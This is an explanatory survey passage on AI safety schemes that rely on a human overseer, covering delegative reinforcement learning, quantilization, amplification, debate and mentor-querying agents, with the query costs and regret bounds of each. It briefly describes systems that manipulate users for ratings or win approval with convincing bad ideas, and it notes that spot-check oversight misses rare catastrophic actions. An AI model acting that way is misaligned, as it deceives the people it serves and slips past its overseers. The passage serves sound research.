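# Query Cost and Capability Ceilings of AI Safety Schemes That Depend on a Human Overseer

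## What a query to an overseer costs, and what a capability ceiling is

Several proposals for building safe artificial intelligence (AI) rely on the judgment of a trusted person. Depending on the proposal, that person demonstrates a task, takes over when the system cannot tell whether an action is safe, or decides which of two answers is better. Researchers call the person an advisor, a mentor, an expert or a judge. The general term is overseer, which also covers a human with machine assistance. A query is one request to the overseer for an action, a demonstration, a comparison or a verdict.

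Dependence on an overseer limits a scheme in two ways. The query cost is the number of queries the scheme needs, multiplied by the time and skill each one takes. The capability ceiling is the limit that this dependence sets on the scheme's performance. A scheme can do well on one and badly on the other. A program that learns to copy an accountant from a few thousand recorded entries has a low query cost, but it will not keep better books than the accountant does. A program that sends every proposal to a panel of accountants may do better than any one of them, but each proposal takes up the panel's time.

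### Why designers rely on a human's judgment

Machine learning needs a training signal, a way to score what the system does. In Go, the rules supply the score. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) observe in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that most useful tasks have no such automatic score, and that developers then tend to use a measurable stand-in, such as user satisfaction in place of long-term benefit to society. A system strongly optimised for satisfaction ratings may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into rating it highly. A person who looks at the behaviour itself has some chance of noticing what the ratings leave out.

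Irreversible mistakes are a separate reason to consult a human overseer. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent with two possible actions. One earns a reward of 1 each round, and the other moves the agent to a state where the reward is 0 forever. Such a state is a trap, meaning that long-term value lost by entering it cannot be recovered. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that does not know which environment it is in can find out only by trying an action, which may lead it into the trap. No learning algorithm does well in both environments, so the missing knowledge has to come from outside. Kosoy points out that people have this knowledge for any task they can already do, but she puts a person in the loop because much of it is intuitive and hard to specify formally.

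Four schemes use the overseer in different ways.

Kosoy proposed **delegative reinforcement learning**, in which the agent acts on its own when it has good grounds to think an action is safe. Otherwise, it lets an advisor act and learns from what the advisor does. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best action at least some of the time.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed **quantilization**, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizing system starts from a base distribution, usually a model of how likely a human is to take each action. It ranks the actions by expected usefulness and picks at random from the top few percent.

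In **iterated amplification**, a human splits a hard question into parts, several copies of the current AI model answer the parts, and the human combines their answers. Developers then train the model to reproduce the combined answer, a step called distillation, and repeat the process with the improved model.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes **debate**, in which two AI agents argue before a human judge. The judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner.

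### Queries in training and queries in deployment

A training query happens once, while developers are building the system, and its cost is spread over everything the system later does. A deployment query recurs as the deployed system does its work. Debate in its basic form needs only training queries. Irving and colleagues note that a finished system can state its answer without an opponent or a judge. An amplified model likewise answers alone after distillation, and a quantilizer can learn its base distribution from demonstrations people gave beforehand. Delegative reinforcement learning is harder to classify because its agent learns in the real environment. The advisor must be on call during operation, although the agent calls less often as it learns which actions are safe.

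Designers can reduce training queries further by training a model to imitate the overseer. Christiano and colleagues did this in their experiments on small algorithmic puzzles, with a hand-written program in the human's place. The imitator had to learn only how to split questions and combine answers, and tens of thousands of examples were enough. Irving and colleagues would let a learned predictor judge most debates and would test it by showing the same debate to a human. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, adds that the model could replace the human more often when it is more confident. All of these savings depend on how well the model imitates the overseer. In amplification, designers must also keep updating the imitator, because the answers it has to combine change as the model being trained improves.

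Overseers in deployment usually save effort by checking only some of the work. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) models this as a task with several stages, of which a person reviews a chosen few. Each review has a cost, and the aim is to find the schedule with the lowest sum of review costs and losses from misaligned work. Whether a sample is enough depends on how much damage one unreviewed action can do. Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* describes the favourable case, in which only average behaviour over long periods matters and developers can collect new data and retrain well before errors add up to anything serious. Spot checks work as quality control in that case, but they give little protection against a rare catastrophic action. If a single action in a month's work is catastrophic and a reviewer looks at one action in fifty, the reviewer will miss it 98% of the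 time.

### The overhead formula

The safety overhead of deployment queries, as a share of what the task would otherwise cost, is

overhead = f × t × w / c

where f is the number of queries per task, t the hours per query, w the overseer's hourly wage and c the cost of the task without oversight.

If a task costs $2 without oversight and a person paid $60 an hour spends three minutes checking it, the check costs $3 and the overhead is 150%. Checking only one task in fifty lowers f from 1 to 0.02, and oversight then costs an average of 6 cents per task, an overhead of 3%.

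The number of training queries does not grow with use, so their cost is spread across all the tasks the system performs. If developers buy 100,000 judgments at the same $3 each, the bill is $300,000. Over 100 million tasks, that adds $0.003 per task, or 0.15% of the $2. Over one million tasks it adds $0.30 per task, and over 100,000 tasks it adds $3, as much as checking every task in deployment.

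The reviewer's skill affects the overhead as much as the frequency of queries does. If only a $300-an-hour specialist can judge the work and needs half an hour, a query costs $150, and even a one-in-fifty check brings the overhead back to 150%. A more experienced reviewer may be faster. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) combines both effects by defining the cost to verify as the wage multiplied by the time until the outcome is known, divided by the reviewer's experience. Wages also rise with experience, and if they rise faster than the time falls, expert checking becomes more expensive even as it becomes quicker. The time in this formula can be longer than the review itself, because the reviewer remains responsible for a mistake until someone discovers it. It ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture capital investment.

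The same model compares this cost with the cost of automation, which falls as computing power and knowledge grow, so c in the overhead formula shrinks. If the cost of the $2 task falls to 20 cents while the check stays at $3, the overhead of full checking rises from 150% to 1,500%, and the overhead of checking one task in fifty rises from 3% to 30%. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to deploy unverified systems where the task can't justify the cost of checking. This prediction is theoretical and not based on measurements of firms, but the overhead will rise if automation gets cheaper and the cost of review stays the same.

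The formula has no term for accuracy, but a low overhead is of little use if the verdicts are wrong. In three user studies of people checking the work of a computer-using AI agent, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that participants missed small but consequential errors in the agent's log of steps. A new display, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. The formula would count this display only as a reduction in overhead.

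The time spent on each query and the number of queries also draw on the same budget. The $300,000 that bought 100,000 three-minute judgments would buy 5,000 one-hour judgments at the same wage. Hilton, in *How much alignment data will we need in the long run*, argues that ordinary carelessness in human data could cause failures as bad as those from questions too hard for people to judge, and that how to prevent it could depend heavily on how much data a scheme needs. A scheme that needs only 5,000 judgments has the budget for several people to argue over each one.

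### Four capability ceilings

Irving and colleagues sort tasks by whether a person can do the task, judge the result, or judge it after someone else has pointed out the flaws. Quantilization and delegative reinforcement learning add a level between doing and judging, for a total of four capability ceilings.

The lowest ceiling is what the overseer can demonstrate. A system that imitates a person can become as good as that person, and somewhat better where the person's errors are random slips that average out over many examples. It may also be far faster and cheaper, but it has no way to learn a skill that is missing from the demonstrations.

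A person's best work, however, is well above their typical work. Someone who drafts a hundred letters will write a few excellent ones. A system that can identify those and produce only letters like them performs at a level the overseer sometimes reaches. A quantilizer works this way, and MIRI describes it as a compromise between a human and a machine that simply maximizes its goal. Kosoy's agent also benefits from a mediocre advisor, provided the advisor has some small probability of taking the best action, because the agent can learn from rewards which action that was and repeat it. Both systems need a way to tell good actions from ordinary ones, and neither reliably finds actions that the person would never take.

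The third ceiling is what the overseer can endorse on inspection, with only the work and its explanation to go on. To endorse an action or answer is to judge it acceptable after whatever explanation and help the scheme provides. Judging is often easier than doing. For example, nobody could work out by hand the motor commands for a robot's backflip, but anyone can see whether the robot landed it. This ceiling is therefore higher than the human's own performance wherever people recognise good ideas that they would not have had. Hubinger makes this argument for training on human approval, but warns that a system that seeks approval may learn to produce bad ideas that sound convincing. Above this ceiling, approval can keep rising while quality does not improve. If the bad ideas take years to be exposed, the scheme will look better than it is until then.

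An overseer cannot judge some work by inspecting it unaided. A novice shown a single move by AlphaZero, a Go program far stronger than any human, cannot tell whether the move is good. But the novice can ask a second copy of the program for its best reply, then for the reply to that, and so on, and count the score when the game ends. Irving and colleagues use this example to explain the highest ceiling, which is what the overseer can verify with adversarial help. The overseer only has to recognise the decisive point once an opponent has raised it, not follow the whole dispute. Their scheme assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

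Experiments with people partially support that assumption. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3%, based on their prior beliefs, to 57.6%, while advice from a single expert arguing for one answer did not produce a similar gain. Even after debate, the judges were wrong more than 40% of the time. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) identifies the likely weak point, which is that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it.

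The four ceilings also cover amplification, which raises one of them by changing who the overseer is. In the version Hubinger calls imitative, the model copies a human who can consult copies of the model, so the demonstration ceiling rises with each round. In the approval-based version, that human and the model copies together inspect the work, so the endorsement ceiling rises instead. Christiano and colleagues intend the method for tasks such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network, which no single person can perform or understand well enough to judge. How far either ceiling can rise depends on whether people can divide such tasks into parts they understand.

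### Regret and competitiveness

Theorems about learning agents usually measure performance by regret, the gap between what the agent achieves and what a reference policy would have achieved in the same situation. Kosoy's reference is the best possible policy. In her two-action example, an agent that falls into the trap in the first round has a regret of about 1,000 after 1,000 rounds and about 10,000 after 10,000. An agent that makes thirty recoverable mistakes that lose one point each has a regret of 30 after either number of rounds, and its average regret per round approaches zero. Researchers look for this second pattern, in which total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, as evidence that an agent has learned its environment.

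An agent can have almost no regret relative to a mediocre human and still be mediocre, so the choice of reference matters. Christiano's low-stakes target compares the system with an aligned model of similar ability and allows a total shortfall proportional to ρk√T, where ρ is the most value one decision can lose, k is the number of decisions made before retraining catches up, and T is the total number of decisions. With a hundred times as many decisions, the allowed total grows only tenfold, so the allowed shortfall per decision falls to a tenth. If one decision can lose everything, ρ is as large as the whole value at stake, and the target allows all of it to be lost.

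Regret does not measure what a rival without the safety scheme could do for the same money. Christiano, among others, has asked that safe AI be competitive with unsafe AI, and Hubinger splits that demand in two. **Training competitiveness** is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing its whole lead. A team twelve months ahead can accept a scheme that adds three months, but a team two months ahead cannot. **Performance competitiveness** is whether the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI for. Training queries affect training competitiveness. A low ceiling affects performance competitiveness, and so, in effect, do deployment queries, since a system that needs a $3 check on every $2 task will not keep the market for that task.

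Two months earlier, *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) divided competitiveness slightly differently, into performance, cost (including the cost of running the system), and date, meaning how soon a project can have the system ready. Kokotajlo notes that in a race won by whoever finishes first, a system twice as capable at half the price still loses if it comes 100 days late. A reader objects in a comment that developers can usually trade performance against cost, and so treats the two as one quantity. Developers can make this trade with oversight by checking one task in fifty instead of every task, which cuts the bill by 98% but lets through any errors in the other forty-nine.

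## Delegative reinforcement learning and other agents that ask for help

As Kosoy's two-action example showed, an agent that learns only by trial may fall into a trap on its first move. Most theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, avoids this problem by assumption, and Kosoy describes two common ways of doing so. Some proofs assume that the environment has no traps. Others split time into episodes and return the agent to its starting point after each one, so a fatal mistake ruins only one episode. Neither assumption suits the cases she has in mind, such as controlling a spaceship or performing surgery, unless developers can train the agent in a good enough simulation.

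The alternative is to let the agent ask someone who already knows which actions are safe. Existing theorems about such agents differ in how many queries the agent needs and in whether it can eventually outperform the person it asks.

### How Kosoy's agent decides when to ask

Kosoy's agent begins with a finite list of hypotheses, all equally probable. Each hypothesis describes both how the environment responds to actions and how the advisor behaves in it. The agent then works as follows:

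1. At the start of each interval of fixed length, it picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to the hypotheses' current probabilities, and adopts the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis still on the list. If the advisor might take this action in the current state under all of them, the agent takes it.
3. If the advisor would never take the action under even one remaining hypothesis, the agent delegates. The advisor acts, and the agent observes the action and its result.
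4. The agent updates the probabilities of the hypotheses and strikes off any that have fallen below a threshold, η.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it was following, then for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the check, and delegates when no action passes.

The check is no more reliable than the advisor. Kosoy assumes that in every state the advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap, and takes an optimal action with probability greater than some number ε. The first condition means that any action the advisor might take is safe, and the second guarantees that the advisor sometimes demonstrates an optimal action.

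In the two-action example there are two hypotheses, "left is safe" and "right is safe". Suppose the agent picks the first and plans to go left. The advisor would never go left if the second hypothesis were true, so the agent delegates. The advisor goes left, so the agent rules out the second hypothesis and never needs to ask again. A single query has solved a problem that the agent could not have solved safely through any amount of unaided learning.

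The threshold η stops the agent from asking for help forever. Without it, a hypothesis with a one-in-a-billion probability could block a good action and force the agent to delegate. However, the threshold may also lead the agent to discard the true hypothesis. With N hypotheses, the probability of this is at most η(N − 1).

### What Kosoy's bounds amount to

Kosoy's agent discounts a reward n steps away by a factor of γⁿ, where γ is slightly less than 1. It in effect plans over a horizon of about 1/α steps, where α = 1 − γ. Kosoy proves that total regret, measured against the best possible policy, is at most of order α^(−3/4), and that the number of delegations is of order α^(−1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, total regret grows at most 1,000-fold and delegations about tenfold. Average regret per step therefore falls to at most a tenth of its earlier value, and the share of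 steps that the agent delegates falls to about a thousandth.

Delegations grow this slowly because the agent has a limited amount to learn. Its initial uncertainty, measured as entropy, is ln N. It delegates only when the remaining hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so each delegation gives it, on average, information of at least order ηε. The number of delegations therefore cannot exceed roughly ln N / (ηε). This number grows with the horizon only because a longer horizon calls for a smaller η, since discarding the true hypothesis would then lose more reward.

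The full bounds contain constants that matter a great deal in practice. As a share of the maximum possible reward, regret is at most

C × Ξ × α^(1/4), where Ξ = [N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t̄ + 1)]^(1/4)

and the probability of more than K delegations is at most

C × (Ξ × α^(1/4) + D/K), where D = [N⁶ × (ln N)³ × (1/ε + A)³ / α]^(1/4).

A is the number of actions, t̄ measures how bad a recoverable mistake can be, and C is a constant whose value Kosoy does not give. The figures below are for C = 1 and t̄ close to 0, the most favourable value for t̄.

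With ten hypotheses, ten actions, ε = 0.1 and α = 10^(−16), Ξ is about 82, regret is at most 0.8% of the maximum, and D is about 5.6 million. At K = 5.6 million, the formula gives a probability slightly above 1, which doesn't limit the number of delegations, but the probability of more than 560 million delegations is at most 1.8%. At the $3 per query of the earlier overhead example, 560 million delegations would cost about $1.7 billion. That is only one query in every 18 million steps, but an agent taking one step per second would need 317 million years to take 10^16 steps. Shorter horizons do not help much, since the regret bound with ten hypotheses falls below 1 only for horizons longer than about 46 million steps.

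The number of hypotheses has the largest effect. With a thousand of them and everything else unchanged, Ξ rises to about 108,000 and the regret bound to 10.8. Regret on this scale cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. The horizon would have to be about 14,000 times longer to bring the bound below 1, and about 3 × 10^12 times longer to bring it back to 0.8%. A thousand hypotheses is not many, since ten yes-or-no facts about the environment give 1,024 combinations.

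These are upper limits, and Kosoy proves no lower bound close to them, so an actual agent might need far fewer queries. The limits are high partly because they cover every hypothesis separately. If we average over the ten hypotheses instead, D falls from 5.6 million to 560,000.

Kosoy's agent can surpass its advisor. Suppose there are ten harmless actions, one with a reward of 1 and the rest with a reward of 0, and the advisor chooses among them at random. The advisor averages a reward of 0.1 per round and still meets both conditions if ε is slightly below 0.1. An agent that always delegated would also average 0.1, but Kosoy's agent learns which action gives the reward and repeats it. The advisor must sometimes take the best action, however, and if it does so only once in 10,000 choices rather than once in ten, D rises about a hundredfold.

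The theorem covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and designers must set η and the interval length in advance for a particular horizon. MIRI, which supported the work, acknowledged in its announcement that the models still rest on many unrealistic simplifying assumptions. It also described two extensions that Kosoy left out of the paper. In one, given certain assumptions, nobody, including the advisor, can tamper with the agent's rewards or the advice it receives. In the other, the agent can mitigate catastrophes that the advisor could not have handled alone.

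### When occasional questions are not enough

Kosoy's agent can stop asking because its list of hypotheses is short. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent without such a list. The agent receives T inputs one after another, and for each it either acts or queries a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. The agent never observes the probabilities. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the run minus its own.

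The impossibility theorem applies to any agent whose number of queries is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than T. For every such agent, there are environments in which the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe but the agent is almost certain to cause one, so regret approaches 1 as T grows. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent sees all of them in advance.

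The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle of the section. Which action is safe varies independently between sections, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections from a query in one.

Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, and that risk changes with the input at a rate of 1. The queries reach at most a tenth of the sections. Elsewhere the agent has to guess, and it makes about 450,000 wrong choices. An overseer who looked at any one of these would see little to worry about, because none carries a risk above 1 in 20,000 and the average is 1 in 40,000. Together, though, they leave the agent about one chance in 77,000 of finishing without a catastrophe.

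Two changes make the problem solvable. The mentor's policy must come from a class of policies that the agent knows in advance, and that class must be simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting where mistakes are recoverable. Plaut and colleagues use two standard measures of simplicity:

- The **Littlestone dimension** is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary who picks each input can force on the best possible learner. If it is finite, the agent can cope with any sequence of inputs.
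- The **VC dimension** is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. If only this is finite, the inputs must also be partly random, so that the adversary can influence where they fall but cannot choose them exactly.

Rules of the form "brake if the distance is below some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1. Their Littlestone dimension is infinite because an adversary can keep choosing distances ever closer to the threshold. In the impossibility proof, the mentor's policy can differ freely between sections, so the VC dimension grows without limit as the number of sections increases.

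Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that uses a standard learning method to keep a weight for each candidate policy. The agent queries the mentor at random times to update the weights. It also queries the mentor whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input on which the mentor took the action the agent now proposes. The random queries keep mistakes infrequent, and the distance rule keeps each mistake from doing much harm.

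Regret then approaches 0 as T grows, and the number of queries grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. For a million steps and ignoring constants, the agent makes 100,000 queries and adds a 1% risk of catastrophe when n = 1, and makes about 720,000 queries and adds a 52% risk when n = 10. These figures also leave out a factor of log T, which is about 14 here and would alone push the smaller query count above a million. The formula therefore describes how queries grow in the long run and does not predict how many a particular system would need. The long-run growth is still discouraging, because for the agent to query on only 1% of steps, T would have to be 10^12 when n = 1 and 10^84 when n = 10.

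This agent can match its mentor but not surpass them, because it never observes how good its actions were and can learn only what the mentor would have done.

In the model just described, an action affects only the current step unless it causes a catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to environments in which actions determine which situations the agent meets next, some changes are permanent, and nobody resets the agent. The comparison with the mentor becomes stricter, because the two start in the same state and then act separately. If the agent's mistakes lead it to a bad state, its performance is still compared with what the mentor would have achieved from the good state the mentor would have reached. The proof divides regret into a part due to worse actions and a part due to worse states.

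Total regret and the number of queries are again both sublinear, even with infinitely many possible states, whereas Kosoy's theorem requires a finite number. Regret grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so over a million steps the average loss per step is about 3% when n = 1 and 53% when n = 10, again ignoring constants. The guarantee is still only that the agent does nearly as well as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues point out that Kosoy's agent can do better than a suboptimal mentor.

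### Pessimistic agents

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) assumes far less about the environment. The agent may consider infinitely many world-models, and what happens next in the world may depend on its entire history. At each step, the agent selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, say 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

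Such an agent would explore very little on its own, so it also has a mentor. It keeps a set of models of the mentor's behaviour, and at each step it samples one mentor-model and one world-model. The agent defers to the mentor if the sampled mentor-model would do better in the sampled world than the agent's own worst-case estimate, by more than a random margin. It also defers when every available plan has a worst-case value of zero.

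The safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, there is a world-model that agrees with the true one until the event occurs and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Earlier observations fit both models equally well, so the agent cannot rule out the second. If β is high enough, the agent has to take this model into account, and it will either avoid causing the event or leave the decision to the mentor. Designers do not need to describe the event or even think of it, but it must be simple enough, in computing time and memory, for the agent's class of models to represent.

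The required pessimism can be extreme. The probability that the agent breaks a precedent is at most (1 − β)/(cw), where w is the initial probability of the true world-model and c is the initial probability, relative to w, of a version of that model that gives no reward after the precedent is broken. If both w and c are one in a thousand, keeping the risk to 1% requires β to be at least 99.999999%. Greater pessimism also lowers the agent's worst-case estimates, which makes it more likely to defer in any given situation. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for an initial period, after which the agent would usually give the true model much more weight. The agent then needs less pessimism, but the initial period uses queries.

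In the long run, the agent's policy becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, and the probability of a query goes to 0. Neither result includes a convergence rate. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bound for environments this general, so the agent could make any finite number of queries in a given period. Running the agent is intractable except with very simple classes of models, although they hope that practical approximations will keep its main properties.

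The pessimistic agent can surpass its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward ½, so its average reward is 0.75. The agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. If it is pessimistic enough, it will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take. Like Kosoy's agent, it improves on the mentor mainly by choosing better among the actions the mentor already takes.

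### Imitation with queries

An agent that does not try to outperform its demonstrator can do without rewards. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that tries only to act as the demonstrator would. It keeps a set of models of the demonstrator and considers those whose probability relative to the rest meets a cutoff λ. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and queries the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

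Suppose two models remain. In one, the demonstrator turns left 70% of the time and right 30%, and in the other, 50% each. The imitator turns left with probability 0.5, turns right with probability 0.3, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. As the models come to agree, the probability of asking shrinks.

The main theorem bounds the sum, over all time, of the cubes of the query probabilities. If w is the initial probability of the true demonstrator model and A is the number of actions, the expected sum is at most Aλ^(−3)(24/w + 12), where the cutoff λ has to be well below w. The expected number of queries in T steps therefore grows no faster than T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million steps before constant factors. Those factors are enormous because the bound on the sum in effect grows with the fourth power of 1/w.

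Cohen and colleagues also ran the imitator on a toy problem, which shows how loose the theorem is. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator begins with about half a million models of the agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it made 487 queries on average, and no client ever left. A client needs a recommendation on about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of recommendations. If all the models start out equally likely, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10^50, so a huge theoretical limit need not mean a huge number of queries. But the toy problem is very easy, because its class of models is tidy and its requests are random, so the result does not show that imitating a real travel agent would take only 500 queries.

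The safety guarantee has a similar weakness. It says that an event stays unlikely when the imitator acts if it would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout. But with the toy example's numbers, the formula gives a probability below 1 only for events that the demonstrator would cause with probability under about e^(−6 × 10^19). The guarantee also requires the world to respond in the same way whoever acts, which may fail if clients treat a machine differently from a person.

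Earlier work achieved much better figures in environments that restart. According to Cohen and colleagues, one method needed on the order of T³/δ demonstrations for an imitator with error δ over episodes of length T. A later method reduced this to order T log(T³/δ) by choosing which moments to ask about, with an extra assumption about the class of imitators. For 100-step episodes and an error of 1%, this reduces the number of demonstrations from 100 million to about 1,800, ignoring constants. The more general result is for tasks that cannot restart, such as a sales representative's relationship with a real client.

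Another experiment they review looked at the demonstrator's convenience. People often find it easier to answer several queries in a row than the same number spread over a day. An imitator can keep asking until its estimated error is well below the level that triggered the first question. It then interrupts the person less often, but makes more queries in total, so it would look worse if only the number of queries were measured.

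The table compares the results for a million steps. For Kosoy's agent, T stands for the horizon 1/α.

| Agent | Growth in queries | At T = 1,000,000, ignoring constants | Compared with the mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | T^(1/4) | 32 | Can surpass |
| Cohen and colleagues | At most T^(2/3) | 10,000 | Can only match |
| Plaut and colleagues | At most T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | 100,000 (n = 1); 720,000 (n = 10) | Can only match |
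| Cohen and Hutter | Query probability goes to 0 at an unknown rate | No figure | Can surpass |

The differences are due more to what each agent knows at the start than to how well it chooses its queries. Kosoy's agent has the lowest figure because it starts with a short list of hypotheses that includes the true one. Even so, with ten hypotheses and a horizon of a million steps, her full regret bound is 2.6, which is too large to guarantee anything.

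### A mentor who never makes a fatal mistake

Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap, but real pilots and surgeons sometimes make fatal mistakes. An advisor who made one per million queries would make about 560 over 560 million delegations. Because of Kosoy's assumption, the agent would also wrongly rule out every hypothesis under which the advisor's action leads to a trap, and it would treat that action as safe from then on.

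Plaut, Zhu and Russell allow the mentor to make mistakes, but the agent then inherits them. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for a million steps, and an agent with no regret has the same 37% chance. A poor mentor can also make regret misleadingly small. If the mentor has a 1% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent has a 0.1% chance, the regret is less than one percentage point, although the agent is ten times less likely to avoid catastrophe. In a 2025 ICML talk, Plaut and colleagues instead measured regret as the difference between the logarithms of these chances, which is 2.3 in this example. They recommend that high-stakes systems have a mentor who is almost always safe, and say that if no such person exists, it may be better not to build the system.

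All these schemes require fairly little of the mentor, who only has to act well in person. Cohen and Hutter contrast this with having a person watch the machine and step in when something looks dangerous. We might trust a person never to carry out a complicated sequence of actions that ends in disaster, but that person may fail to recognise the sequence when a machine carries it out.

A suitable mentor may also be unavailable. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) notes that a capable mentor can be costly or impractical at scale, and studies an agent that may abstain from acting instead of asking. The agent starts with a policy that works well on familiar inputs. If every input is far from the familiar ones, sublinear regret is impossible, because the agent has no safe way to learn when it should act. The approach also requires abstaining to be harmless, which is plausible for a program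 that suggests diagnoses but not for a car on a motorway.

### A known class of policies

Each of these agents must start with the truth, or the mentor's policy, among the possibilities it considers. Cohen and colleagues admit this is infeasible in many settings, since a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. They suggest a close approximation might be enough but have not proved it.

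Designers can make the class larger so that it is more likely to contain something close to the truth, but this loosens the bounds or increases computing time. Kosoy's regret bound grows roughly as N^1.5, and the imitation limit grows, in effect, as the fourth power of 1/w. The algorithm of Plaut, Zhu and Russell takes more computing time. With n = 1, a million steps and a class of VC dimension 10, their method may have to keep weights for up to 10^56 policies. They leave open whether a faster algorithm exists.

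### Similar inputs that call for similar actions

Plaut and colleagues replace Kosoy's list of hypotheses with an assumption they call local generalization. If the mentor's action was safe for one input, it must be nearly as safe for any nearby input, and the difference in risk can be at most proportional to the distance between the inputs. They show that the agent needs some assumption of this kind. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, no algorithm with sublinear queries could avoid all mistakes, even for a class with finite VC dimension and partly random inputs.

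Whether the assumption holds depends on how the system measures distance. Two patients' charts may be identical except for a line recording a penicillin allergy. They are very close by most simple measures, yet the prescription that cures one patient may kill the other. Plaut and colleagues reply that the inputs can be any description of the situation, as long as some description exists in which nearby cases are alike, and that the algorithm needs only the distances. Those distances must still place the two charts far apart.

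A description detailed enough to do this for allergies, drug interactions and other relevant factors will usually have many dimensions, and the query count rises with the number of dimensions, n. With n = 100, the formula gives about 966,000 queries in a million steps, so the mentor would be handling nearly every step.

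## Quantilization: choosing among actions a human might take

Unlike agents that ask when unsure, a quantilizer does not need a mentor on call, because it works from a record or model of what people usually do and limits how far its actions may depart from it.

The goal that designers write down, here called the stated utility, scores each action but may leave out some of what they want. In MIRI's example, a system is told to win money on the stock market, but its utility ignores a market crash that it might cause by accident. Harm that the stated utility leaves out is a hidden cost. A system that always takes the highest-scoring action will incur hidden costs whenever that action happens to cause such harm.

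### How a quantilizer chooses

Carey (2019) formally defines quantilization in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and let q be a number between 0 and 1. A q-quantilizer ranks actions from highest to lowest stated utility and goes down the list until the actions it has passed have a total probability of q under D. It then picks one of them at random, in proportion to D, so each has a probability of D(a)/q. An action that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability, and actions below it get none.

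Suppose a broker has four options, listed here in order of expected profit:

| Action | Person | 0.1-quantilizer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread a false rumour | 2% | 20% | 100% |
| Buy a promising share | 8% | 80% | 0% |
| Buy an index fund | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Do nothing | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The quantilizer usually makes a better trade than the person would, but it spreads the rumour ten times as often. With q = 0.02, it would spread the rumour every time.

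### The cost guarantee

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If c(a) is the hidden cost of action a and is never negative, it follows that

expected hidden cost = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a. The sum on the right is the person's own expected hidden cost. If the rumour does $1 million of damage and the other actions do none, the broker's expected hidden cost is $20,000 and the 0.1-quantilizer's is $200,000, which is exactly the limit.

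The designers do not need to know which actions are harmful. One objection to systems with modest goals is that they might reach those goals by building a maximizer. If people would build one in one decision out of ten million, a 0.01-quantilizer will build one in at most one out of 100,000.

Jessica Taylor also proved that if the designers know only the person's average hidden cost, k, no other method can get more stated utility under the same guaranteed limit on expected cost. Suppose a method makes one action t times as likely as it was for the person. If all of the hidden cost comes from that action, the method's expected cost is tk. To guarantee an expected cost of at most k/q, the method must therefore make no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the person. A quantilizer gets the most stated utility within that limit by raising the best actions to their maximum probability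 and dropping the rest.

If a method takes an action that the person would never take, there is no limit on the harm it could do. Carey points out that this applies to many systems that optimise a weighted sum of reward and resemblance to a human. When actions vary continuously, any single action has a base probability of zero, so a system that settles on a single action has no guarantee of limited harm.

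The proof also requires that the stated utility never undervalues an action. Carey works out what happens when it does:

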